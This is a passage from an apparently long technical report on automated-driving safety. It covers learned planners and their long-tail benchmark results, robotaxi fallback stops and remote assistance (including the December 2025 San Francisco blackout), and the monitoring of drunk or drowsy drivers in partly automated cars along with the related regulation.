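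The planner takes 99 milliseconds to run, during which a car at 20 m/s travels two metres. That is fast enough for both examples above, unlike the vision-language monitors that took tens of seconds. The full response may take longer, because the planner may need several images before it treats a drift as a danger. An explanation in words adds little once an oncoming car is two seconds away, because the useful facts are distances and speeds. It could help more in the preceding minute, when a planner might connect a car's weaving with its missing headlights and drop back.

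A developer can combine the two approaches, because RSS doesn't depend on how a car plans its path. The learned planner generates a path, and a separate program rejects any path that would break the distance rules. This check takes little computation because it compares the robotaxi with each nearby road user separately and applies the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. It relies on accurate distances and speeds, so it can't correct for a car that the sensors have missed.

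### Results on long-tail benchmarks

Researchers test learned planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded moment, and the researchers score the path without driving it. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what it encounters next. A planner that scores well in open-loop tests doesn't reliably drive well in closed-loop tests.

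Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the main open-loop test for rare events. It contains 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, including some with drivers who ignore traffic lights and some with oncoming vehicles that cut across the car's path. To judge how rare such events are, Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Software picked out 0.1 percent of the distance, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

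For each event, trained raters score three possible paths out of 10. They deduct two points for a path that is unsafe, illegal or late to react, and one point for needless braking or slow progress. A planner gets a path's score s if it stays close enough to that path. Farther away, the score falls to

s × 0.1^(r − 1),

where r is the planner's distance from the path divided by the allowed distance. Three seconds ahead, the allowance at 11 m/s or more is one metre to the side and four metres along the road. The planner gets the best score that any of the three paths gives it, averaged over two points in time, and never less than 4.

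*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) and *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) report more recent closed-loop results. Both used AlpaSim, the simulator that Nvidia used for Alpamayo-R1, and both also tested Alpamayo-1.5, a later Nvidia model. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a recent open-loop result.

| Planner | Test | Type | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Waymo's long-tail test set | Open-loop | 7.99 out of 10 | Xu and colleagues |
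| Streaming Intent | Waymo's long-tail validation set | Open-loop | 7.96 out of 10; best earlier model 7.91 | *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Nvidia's challenging cases | Open-loop | Average error of 0.87 m over six seconds; 0.99 m without reasoning | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 75 challenging scenarios | Closed-loop | 25% fewer close encounters than without reasoning | *Alpamayo-R1* |
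| Alpamayo-1.5 | AlpaSim | Closed-loop | Close encounters in 37% of runs; at fault in 11% | *Qwen-Drive-1.0* |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | AlpaSim | Closed-loop | Close encounters in 41% of runs; at fault in 11% | *Qwen-Drive-1.0* |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Long-tail events in AlpaSim | Closed-loop | Collisions in 58.8% | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Long-tail events in AlpaSim | Closed-loop | Collisions in 61.1% | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
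| Alpamayo-R1 after extra training | Long-tail events in AlpaSim | Closed-loop | No collisions | Liu, Chen and colleagues |

A planner could score near 8 on Waymo's test by choosing a perfect path two-thirds of the time and a completely wrong one the rest of the time, because wrong paths still get 4 points. The test is also a poor measure of response time. Raters choose a moment when the recording car has already started to brake or steer, and the planner receives that car's recent motion as input, which is a clue that something is wrong. Nvidia's open-loop error counts only the best of six proposed paths, even though a car can drive only one.

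The closed-loop collision rates are alarming, but the samples are small. Liu, Chen and colleagues report simulating 53 events, but their percentages fit a total of only 17 or 18 (61.1 percent, for example, is 11 collisions in 18 events). Even with no collisions in 18 events, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent. Most of the improvement came from ordinary driving data. Extra training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives reduced Alpamayo-R1's collision rate from 58.8 to 11.1 percent, and adding rare events eliminated the remaining two collisions.

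Fault is hard to judge in these simulations. In Nvidia's version of the test, other vehicles replay their recorded paths, so a car behind can't respond when the planner slows down. The at-fault figure excludes these rear-end encounters, which probably explains much of the difference between 37 and 11 percent. Excluding them is fair when the planner slows down for a good reason, but it also leaves out cases where the planner brakes hard for no reason and the car is hit from behind, which is the main danger of a false alarm.

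A long-tail dataset may also contain few urgent events. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of about 20,000 long-tail clips, grades each clip by difficulty. In 81 percent, the car has to adjust its driving but isn't close to a conflict. Another 18 percent contain higher risks, such as those requiring strong braking or an evasive lane change, and only 0.4 percent are in the top grade. A planner could do well on most of these clips by slowing down early.

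The table has no separate results for drunk or drowsy drivers. A tester could get them by running the red-light and oncoming examples in closed loop, with the other driver set never to respond. The test should record when the robotaxi first brakes or steers, the speed of any impact, and whether a following car hits it. Repeating each scene with a driver who stops or steers back in time would show how often the planner reacts unnecessarily.

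## Stopping safely and asking a person for help

A robotaxi has about two seconds to avoid an oncoming drunk driver, so its software must respond without human help. Dead traffic signals, closed ramps and crash scenes usually leave more time. If the software can't work out what to do there, the car can slow down, stop and contact a person. When a vehicle can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a stable stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping is supposed to carry less risk than driving on, but another driver can still hit the stopped car, or the car can block an ambulance.

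### The fallback sequence

If workers have closed a freeway ramp with cones but the robotaxi's map still shows it as open, the car would typically go through five steps.

1. Notice the difficulty. The software detects that the cones contradict the map. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the reasons for stopping into faults, reaching the edge of the operational design domain, and unexpected events such as this one.
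2. Reduce the risk. The car slows down and leaves more room around it.
3. Choose a stopping place. On a city street this may be the kerb. On a freeway, the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk.
4. Call for assistance. The car sends its question and a view of the scene to a remote assistant.
5. Resume, or wait for retrieval. The car continues on a new route, or a roadside crew comes to move it.

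The remote assistant may not answer. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they handle remote assistance, including Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a missing answer should not affect safety, because the truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its cars keep driving while they wait for advice, and that the software resolves the vast majority of their requests before a person answers.

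Resuming the trip has its own risks. If a car has stopped beside a highway because of heavy rain and the rain ends, a remote operator has to judge whether the car can safely rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

### When stopping adds danger

Stopping on a highway is riskier than stopping on a slow street because other cars approach faster. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop from 30 mph, but 104 metres from 65 mph. A drowsy driver who takes a second longer to react needs another 29 metres to stop from 65 mph.

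By stopping in the right-hand lane of US 101 in October 2025, the misrouted Waymo avoided driving farther on a freeway outside its operational design domain, but it was exposed to traffic coming from behind. Continuing to an exit or a wide shoulder might have been safer. Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it leaves the lane. At that speed, 20 metres takes 22 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training, so it did not use it on US 101.

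A car can also do harm by moving after it has stopped. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her along the road. The safest action after the impact was to stay still. Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide that month. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which robotaxis stopped badly, attributes the additional harm to a sudden stop, although its own table records that the car dragged her.

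Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, because it clears the lane. Waymo designed its cars to pull over whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. In its letter, Waymo doesn't explain how the software first checks that nobody is under the car or beside a wheel. Testers should therefore include scenes in which a drunk driver knocks a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and continue each scene after the first impact.

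Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents or groups of incidents and sort them by the part of the software that needs improvement: perception, planning or control. A developer can use this to assign the repair. Sorting by the step that failed is more useful for judging a fallback, and the table does this for six of the 11.

| Step that failed | What happened | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the difficulty | Driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires | California, reported at a 2024 hearing |
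| Reducing the risk | Driverless cars stopped suddenly, which held up traffic and caused accidents | California, reported at the same hearing |
| Choosing a stopping place | Several cars pulled over in a storm and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp | Austin |
| Choosing a stopping place | A car stopped in the road near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance | Austin, 2026 |
| Resuming | A car moved off after police had pulled it over, then stopped again | San Francisco, 2022 |
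| Waiting for retrieval | About ten cars stopped at once in narrow streets and could not clear the road | San Francisco, 2023 |

The full list also includes a delivery robot that held up a fire engine. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. It also can't be used to estimate how often stopping goes wrong, because nobody reports a robotaxi that pulls over without trouble and soon leaves. But it shows that failures occur throughout the sequence, so a test that ends when the car stops moving would miss about half of the kinds of failure in the table.

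### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote assistants interpret a scene, suggest a path or approve a plan, and the automated driving system decides whether and how to act on their advice. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes. The companies' letters, and later answers collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), show how five of the companies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving.

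| Company | What a remote helper may do | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest paths; move a stopped car onto a shoulder at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
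| Tesla | Advise or change the path; as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Delay matters most in remote driving. With a 300-millisecond delay, a remote driver would see a car moving at 10 mph about 1.3 metres behind its true position, and each command would take more time to reach the car. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and reports that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

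The office also objects that Waymo's helpers in the Philippines have a slower connection than those in the United States. The difference of a tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car, but it is small compared with the seconds a helper needs to look at a scene and answer a question, or the minutes that a shortage of helpers can add.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently operate without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits. He therefore considers them part of the safety system and sets four conditions for relying on them: the vehicle must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the situation, and the system must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants to an acceptable level.

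It is hard for a car to recognize when it needs help because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. When a senator asked seven companies how often human helpers intervene, all of them refused to say. That number would help outsiders judge how much the cars depend on people and how many helpers they need, but it would not reveal missed requests, because a robotaxi that drives into a fire scene without asking for help adds nothing to the count. Testers can count missed requests the same way they count missed alarms, by replaying known atypical events.

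A helper may need more than a live view to understand a scene. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian on the ground whom the car may have struck, and a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back. Waymo's helpers work from a general pool instead of watching particular cars. Each handles one request, usually in seconds, then moves on to a different car. Waymo trains them with lectures, shadowing and simulations based on recorded events, tests them on each type of request, and retrains them every six months. It also measures their correctness and handling time. Speed is useful when many cars are waiting, but a helper under time pressure may not look back at what happened before the request.

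About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The senator's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it teaches them the road rules where its cars operate and leaves collisions and other complex emergencies to a team based in the United States. A licence is weak evidence either way, because an ordinary driving test doesn't cover interpreting an unfamiliar scene through a remote car's cameras. It would be more informative if the companies published how often helpers in each location give wrong answers about the same recorded scenes.

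Waymo says its remote helpers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Koopman expects complicated scenes to take tens of seconds or longer. The average can still be short, because simple requests, such as checking whether the car is clean, may greatly outnumber difficult ones. Helpers' limited control over the car can be a bigger problem than delay. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a San Francisco fire chief says remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. Letting helpers drive slowly, as Tesla does, might solve this, but it adds the risks of remote driving and of unauthorised access to the controls.

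The companies' main protection against helpers' mistakes is that the car can reject bad advice. If a helper suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and Waymo has published a video of its car waiting for one. This protection works much less well when the helper is supplying a fact. In Koopman's example, a car's software can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so it sends the question to a helper. If the helper gets the colour wrong, the software can't be expected to correct the answer. A Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information.

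Waymo provides about 400,000 paid trips a week, so even a low error rate among helpers matters. If one trip in ten produced a question that only a person could answer, and helpers answered one in 1,000 of those questions wrongly, they would give 40 wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, but testers should simulate them to find out which are harmful.

Helpers can also be drunk or drowsy. Waymo gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45 percent of its helpers every three months. No comparable test exists for sleepiness, so the companies rely on breaks, training and self-reporting. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, and May Mobility's helpers confirm before each shift that they are well rested.

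### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Many of these requests came close together, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

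Waymo's account doesn't include the number of cars that got stuck. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts it at over 1,500 robotaxis, and KQED gives a similar figure. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stall at several intersections, so the number of cars may be lower. Waymo had just over 3,000 vehicles in six cities two months later, so 1,500 separate cars would have been about half its cars nationwide. "Nearly 1,600 stoppages" is therefore the more credible description.

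The other counts agree more closely. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks made 62 and that first responders moved cars in two instances. SFCTA also found that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times in all.

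A small calculation shows how such delays build up. Suppose 100 cars call at the same moment, ten helpers are available and each call takes two minutes. The helpers answer the calls in ten groups of ten. If s is the time per call and c the number of helpers, the car in position k waits

W = s × ⌊(k − 1)/c⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For the last car, this is 2 × 9, or 18 minutes before help begins.

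| Change | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 min | 18 min |
| 20 helpers instead of 10 | 4 min | 8 min |
| One minute per call instead of two | 4.5 min | 9 min |
| 50 calls instead of 100 | 4 min | 8 min |

This assumes that no more calls arrive. Ten helpers can answer five calls a minute. If calls come in faster than that, the queue grows until they slow down or the company adds staff. Stalled cars can also cause new calls by blocking other cars. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking one another, so helpers may have to free them in a particular order.

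Waymo told the senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. KQED describes 70 as the number employed, but Waymo would have to employ more people than that to keep 70 on duty every hour of the week. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a two-minute request, 70 helpers working on nothing else would have needed 200 minutes to answer them all, or 33 minutes if each request took 20 seconds. A staff large enough for average demand can still be too small when many requests arrive together, especially since the same helpers also serve other cities.

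Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him on the staffing and the hotline, but the software also sent requests about a situation that Waymo had designed it to handle. Waymo has since changed the software so that it can inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, and cars don't have to send a request at each dead signal. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave the city no numbers.

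Removing needless requests is probably the better fix, because it prevents the queue from forming. But the car then makes alone some decisions that a person used to check. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 signals without incident, but helpers had confirmed some of those crossings, so the record doesn't show how safe the cars would be without them. The fix also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake could produce thousands of different questions at once about cracked roads and fallen walls. Koopman urges companies to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

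Sorting calls by urgency would help in any of these cases. In the example with 100 calls, moving the last call to the front would save that car 18 minutes and delay only nine others, by two minutes each. Waymo told the city that it had created a system for setting priorities. But helpers can prioritize a car blocking an ambulance only if they know about the ambulance, and they may learn of it through the hotline on which the dispatcher waited 53 minutes. From July 2026, a California law required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. Testers can check this by simulating a large outage, including calls from dispatchers, and measuring the longest waits as well as the average.

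### Emergency scenes and the regulator's letter

The blackout was unusual in scale, but emergency crews also meet stalled robotaxis on ordinary days. In a letter dated 8 July to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over several months. The agency had documented cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't name any companies or give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell whether the problem had grown faster than the fleets.

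NHTSA calls the failure a "functional insufficiency", meaning the vehicle lacks an ability it needs even when nothing is broken. It also says emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases.

The letter doesn't mention remote assistance, although Markey (2026) had asked NHTSA in March to investigate it. Remote assistance is a poor substitute for recognising an emergency scene early, because seconds matter to firefighters and a car that stops in front of a fire engine to ask for advice is already in the way. A car that recognised the flashing lights from a distance could turn onto another road before reaching the scene.

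NHTSA told developers to make the problem a priority and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It did not ask for written replies, so the companies' answers don't have to become public. Waymo had already acknowledged at San Francisco's hearing in March that cities rely too much on first responders to move its cars. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so its cars would avoid a scene before they could see it. Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

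Some commercial robotaxis also respond to traffic officers' gestures, according to an independent review cited by Tandon and colleagues. They also describe a neural network that recognised such gestures correctly almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. That test used controlled conditions and a limited set of standard gestures, and nobody knows how well the network would work in smoke or heavy rain. A tester can start with NHTSA's list and combine flares, smoke, cones and an officer's gestures in different ways. The tester should run each scene once with a helper available and once with no answer, to find out whether the car still leaves the road clear for an ambulance.

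## When the drunk or drowsy driver is in the automated car

A robotaxi company can test its remote helpers for alcohol and limit their shifts, but nobody does this for the owner of a partly automated car, even though the car may depend on its owner far more than a robotaxi depends on its helpers. A Level 2 driver must supervise throughout, so an impaired one is a danger for the whole trip. At Level 3, the danger comes when the system alerts the driver to take over. The passengers of a Level 4 car can be drunk or asleep, but only while the car stays within its operational design domain. A privately owned car that could drive itself only on freeways would have to find somewhere to park if its owner was still drunk at the exit.

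A California bill, AB 2502, would draw the legal line between Levels 3 and 4 by applying drunk-driving law to anyone who deliberately sets a vehicle at Levels 0 to 3 in motion. The state Assembly passed it 74 to 0. *Vehicles* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis for a June 2026 hearing, explains that prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone in the back seat of a fully autonomous car was driving. The bill's author cites a man who passed out in a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge in 2018 with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. He told an officer he hadn't been driving, because the car was "on autopilot".

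### Why supervising makes people sleepy

Someone driving manually makes small corrections all the time. Automation takes over that work and leaves the driver with the monotonous task of watching the road. Researchers call the resulting tiredness passive fatigue.

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) compared 60 people who drove a simulator either manually or with automation. Some were short of sleep, and the others were tired mainly from the long drive. With automation, drivers' faces showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Several people in the automated group closed their eyes for long periods. Simulators may make people less vigilant, but both groups used one, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

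Trust also reduces attention, even among test drivers in prototype vehicles, such as the Uber operator in Tempe, whose job is to watch the car. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), seven people acted as test drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. Software checked whether each person's head pointed towards the pedestrians and vehicles that the car had detected, and it rated attention as low on 10 of the laps. The researchers also observed attention declining as people got used to the technology. However, the software divided the laps into two groups by similarity and would have rated some as low even if everyone had been attentive, so the result doesn't measure how often people were inattentive.

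The rate of uncorrected mistakes is the rate at which the automation makes mistakes multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. If a prototype makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its test driver misses one in 100, one mistake goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers then cut the software's mistakes to a tenth, but the test driver now has so little to do that they miss one in five, the uncorrected rate doubles to one every 50,000 miles.

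### How a driver monitoring system works

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is attentive and fit to drive. Most systems combine several signals because each signal has its own weakness.

| Signal | What the system measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Small forces from hands on the wheel | Hands resting on the rim can be enough |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | A phone in front of the windscreen can pass for the road |
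| Eyelid closure | How long and how often the eyes close | Sunglasses or a covered camera can hide the eyes |
| Head position | The direction of the face, from points such as the corners of the eyes | The eyes can move about 15 degrees before the head has to turn |
| Control of the car | Weaving and erratic steering | Automation steers, so the driver's weaving disappears |
| Alcohol in breath or skin | Blood alcohol concentration | No production car has a passive sensor that can measure the legal limit |

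Researchers often measure drowsiness with PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyelids are at least 80 percent closed. A driver whose eyes are closed for nine seconds in a minute scores 15 percent. But an alert driver who suddenly falls asleep for five seconds scores only 8 percent for that minute, even though a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in that time. A system therefore needs a separate alarm for a single long closure.

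Alcohol is harder to detect from a driver's behaviour. In *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction*, Koch, Maritsch and colleagues (2023) used a driver-facing camera to monitor 30 people in a simulator, both sober and after drinking alcohol. Their system detected any alcohol with an AUROC of 0.88 and levels above 0.05 g/dL with an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this second detector would flag about 69 percent of drivers at or below 0.05 g/dL when set to catch 95 percent of those above it. If it were set to flag only one in 1,000 drivers at or below that level, it would catch about 3 percent of those above it.

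Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, warns that 99.9 percent accuracy could still produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The number would probably be higher, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 227 million. The same report cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. If a detector caught 99.9 percent of those and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of sober trips, only about 36 percent of its alarms would be correct.

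A false alarm from this kind of detector could leave a sober person unable to drive home. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, told regulators that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Applied to NHTSA's count of trips, that rate would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day. A car could give flagged drivers a breath test before refusing to start, so that most sober drivers could still drive. But that test would not be passive, and the US law on this technology calls for passive detection.

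### Taking over while drunk or drowsy

At Level 3, a drowsy driver has to wake up, understand the traffic and control the car. Vogelpohl and colleagues ended their simulated drives with a request to take over in a critical situation. Sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds (standard deviation 2.1) to switch off the automation, while those tired mainly by the long drive took 2.4 seconds (standard deviation 0.9). About 30 percent of the sleep-deprived drivers, probably only about five people, accounted for the difference.

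Switching off the automation is easier than resuming full control of the car. People who had been using it took longer than manual drivers to check their speed, and were more likely to stay behind a braking vehicle than to overtake it. Staying behind can be safer, but it could also mean they didn't yet know whether the next lane was free.

In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) gave 36 people in a simulator either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05 or 0.08 g/dL. At 0.08, drivers took longer to resume driving and controlled their speed and lane position less well. At 0.05, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

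UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. This is three times the average response time of the sleep-deprived drivers in Vogelpohl and colleagues' study. Only about one in 1,700 of those drivers would need longer than ten seconds if their response times followed a bell curve, but response times usually have a longer upper tail, and a driver in deep sleep may not respond at all. Ten seconds is enough for most tired drivers to take hold of the wheel, but the experiments don't show that it is enough for them to drive well. Waking also leaves people groggy, sometimes for many minutes.

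To prevent such takeovers, the regulation requires the system to monitor the driver continuously. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two kinds of evidence, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and if nothing changes within 15 seconds, it must ask them to take over. In the slowest case, a driver who falls asleep could go 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about two kilometres in that time. A Level 3 system should be able to drive that far safely by itself, but a Level 2 system can't be relied on to do so, which makes early detection more urgent in a Level 2 car.

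These checks are designed to detect drivers who are asleep or absent, so a drunk driver who blinks, moves and takes the wheel promptly can pass all of them. If a system did detect that its driver was drunk, continuing to a suitable stopping place would be safer than asking the driver to take over.

### From a warning to a stop

At about 2 a.m. on 24 April 2026, Florida troopers found a woman unresponsive at the wheel of a Tesla in the middle lane of Interstate 75 near Sarasota. Police said her blood alcohol level was more than twice the legal limit. According to IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI*, the car had given a series of warnings, slowed when she didn't respond, and stopped in its lane.

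Police identified the system as Autopilot, and Guessing Headlights' *Florida Woman Finds Out Her Tesla Isn’t a Designated Driver* also attributes this to the authorities. IBTimes UK quotes no confirmation from Tesla. Autopilot steers and controls speed within a lane, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and respond to traffic signals. Both are Level 2 systems, so the woman was the driver either way. The difference matters more for judging the stop, because a car that can change lanes might have been able to reach the shoulder.

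Drivers' own accounts are even less reliable. In August 2026, an Arizona trooper stopped a Tesla travelling at 78 mph on the shoulder of a freeway in a 55 mph construction zone. Police arrested the driver for drunk driving. He claimed that the car was in self-driving mode, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI*, but he had an obvious reason to blame the car. Investigators need the vehicle's data to settle such claims, and no federal rule requires Level 2 cars to record it.

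Stopping was probably better than letting the Florida car continue with an unconscious driver, but a stopped car had already led to a death in Texas. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, was travelling at about 75 mph on a San Antonio interstate when it hit a Honda standing in the centre lane. The Honda's driver, who was drunk, died. The Ford's driver had been distracted by the car's screen, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. A driver just ahead had changed lanes in time, so an attentive person could have avoided the Honda.

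NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that the Ford's collision avoidance system likely could not handle the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and darkness. A car that stops in a traffic lane at night therefore depends on approaching drivers being awake, and some of them may also be relying on automation to drive.

The report also covers a crash in Philadelphia eight days later, in which another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by substance use, had probably been using her phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

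In San Antonio, the weakness was a timer that restarted whenever the driver glanced at the road. Suppose such a timer sounds an alarm after five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second never triggers it, despite watching the road only 10 percent of the time. A system that totaled the time spent looking away would count 27 seconds out of every 30.

Drivers can also defeat the sensors on purpose. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that sunglasses or a piece of paper can defeat Tesla's cabin camera, and that hands resting on the wheel can satisfy its torque check. Infrared cameras can see through some sunglasses (Gerling Konrad et al.), but not through paper. A car could treat a blocked camera as an absent driver and keep the automation from engaging.

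NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Tesla had recalled about two million vehicles in 2023 to improve its checks on driver attention. The videos show that some drivers still got past the checks, but not how many, since they include only people whom someone happened to film. In October 2026, the California Highway Patrol released footage of a Tesla hitting a patrol car and injuring two people. *Dashcam* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the driver claimed to have been asleep with self-driving on.

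A driver who wakes during the warnings can make matters worse by jerking the wheel. If the car accelerates sideways at 4 m/s², it covers the spare 90 cm to the lane line in under 0.7 seconds. The system could ignore brief tugs and hand over control only once the driver is steering steadily with their eyes on the road. This would also delay an alert driver who has seen a hazard that the car has missed, so a tester should try both cases.

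### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024 for Level 2 systems, requires cars to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate warnings, and stop if the driver stays unresponsive. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

The European Union has required drowsiness warnings on new cars since 2024. Driver monitoring became mandatory on all new vehicles there on 7 July 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, though that date applied to distraction warnings. EU law also requires new cars to have a standard connection for an alcohol interlock, a device that prevents the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but it doesn't require the interlock itself.

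The United States has a more ambitious law but no rule to implement it. In November 2021, Congress told the Department of Transportation to require technology in new passenger vehicles that passively detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024, but its February 2026 report gave no date for a rule. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the law's funding. A separate bill to repeal the law was still waiting for a committee vote the following month. By 24 October, NHTSA still had not formally proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

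NHTSA gives two reasons for the delay besides accuracy. First, it needs a repeatable test. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a built-in breath or touch sensor on which to develop the test procedure. Second, the agency must decide what a car should do after detecting impairment. Refusing to move is reasonable before the trip begins, but stopping in a traffic lane may create a new danger.

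The NTSB argues that missing the deadline exposes the public to impaired drivers. It also wants federal performance requirements for driver monitoring, which could come sooner because they don't depend on measuring alcohol. The Florida car didn't need an alcohol sensor to respond to a driver who had stopped reacting. A rule could require every Level 2 car to detect closed eyes, count repeated glances away and treat a covered camera as a fault. These checks would catch many drunk drivers who pass out, but would miss those who stay awake and watch the road.

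## Setting the pass mark with a model of a competent driver

It is fairly easy to check whether a car detects its driver's closed eyes, but harder to say how well a robotaxi must respond when an oncoming driver has fallen asleep. The robotaxi can't be expected to avoid every collision, because some leave no time or room to escape. Testers therefore need a pass mark, and there are four common ways to set one.

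| Standard | Example of a pass mark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | No more deaths per mile than human drivers cause now | The average includes drunk and drowsy drivers |
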